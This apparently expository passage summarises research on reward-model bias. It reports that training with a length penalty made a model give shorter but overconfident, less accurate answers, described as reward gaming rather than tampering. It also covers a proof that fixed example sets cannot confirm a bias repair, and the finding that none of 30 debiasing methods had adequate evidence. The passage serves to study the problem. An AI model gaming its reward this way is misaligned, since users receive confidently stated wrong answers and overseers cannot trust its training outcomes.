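With no penalty (λ = 0), training left the model's confidence and accuracy unchanged. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. This was gaming rather than tampering, since the model never altered the reward model or the text it received. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of example answers can't distinguish replacing one bias with another from a successful repair, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every example. The evaluator also has to examine the model's answers after training on the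 repaired reward. They found that none of 30 published methods for removing such biases had enough reported evidence to show that it worked.
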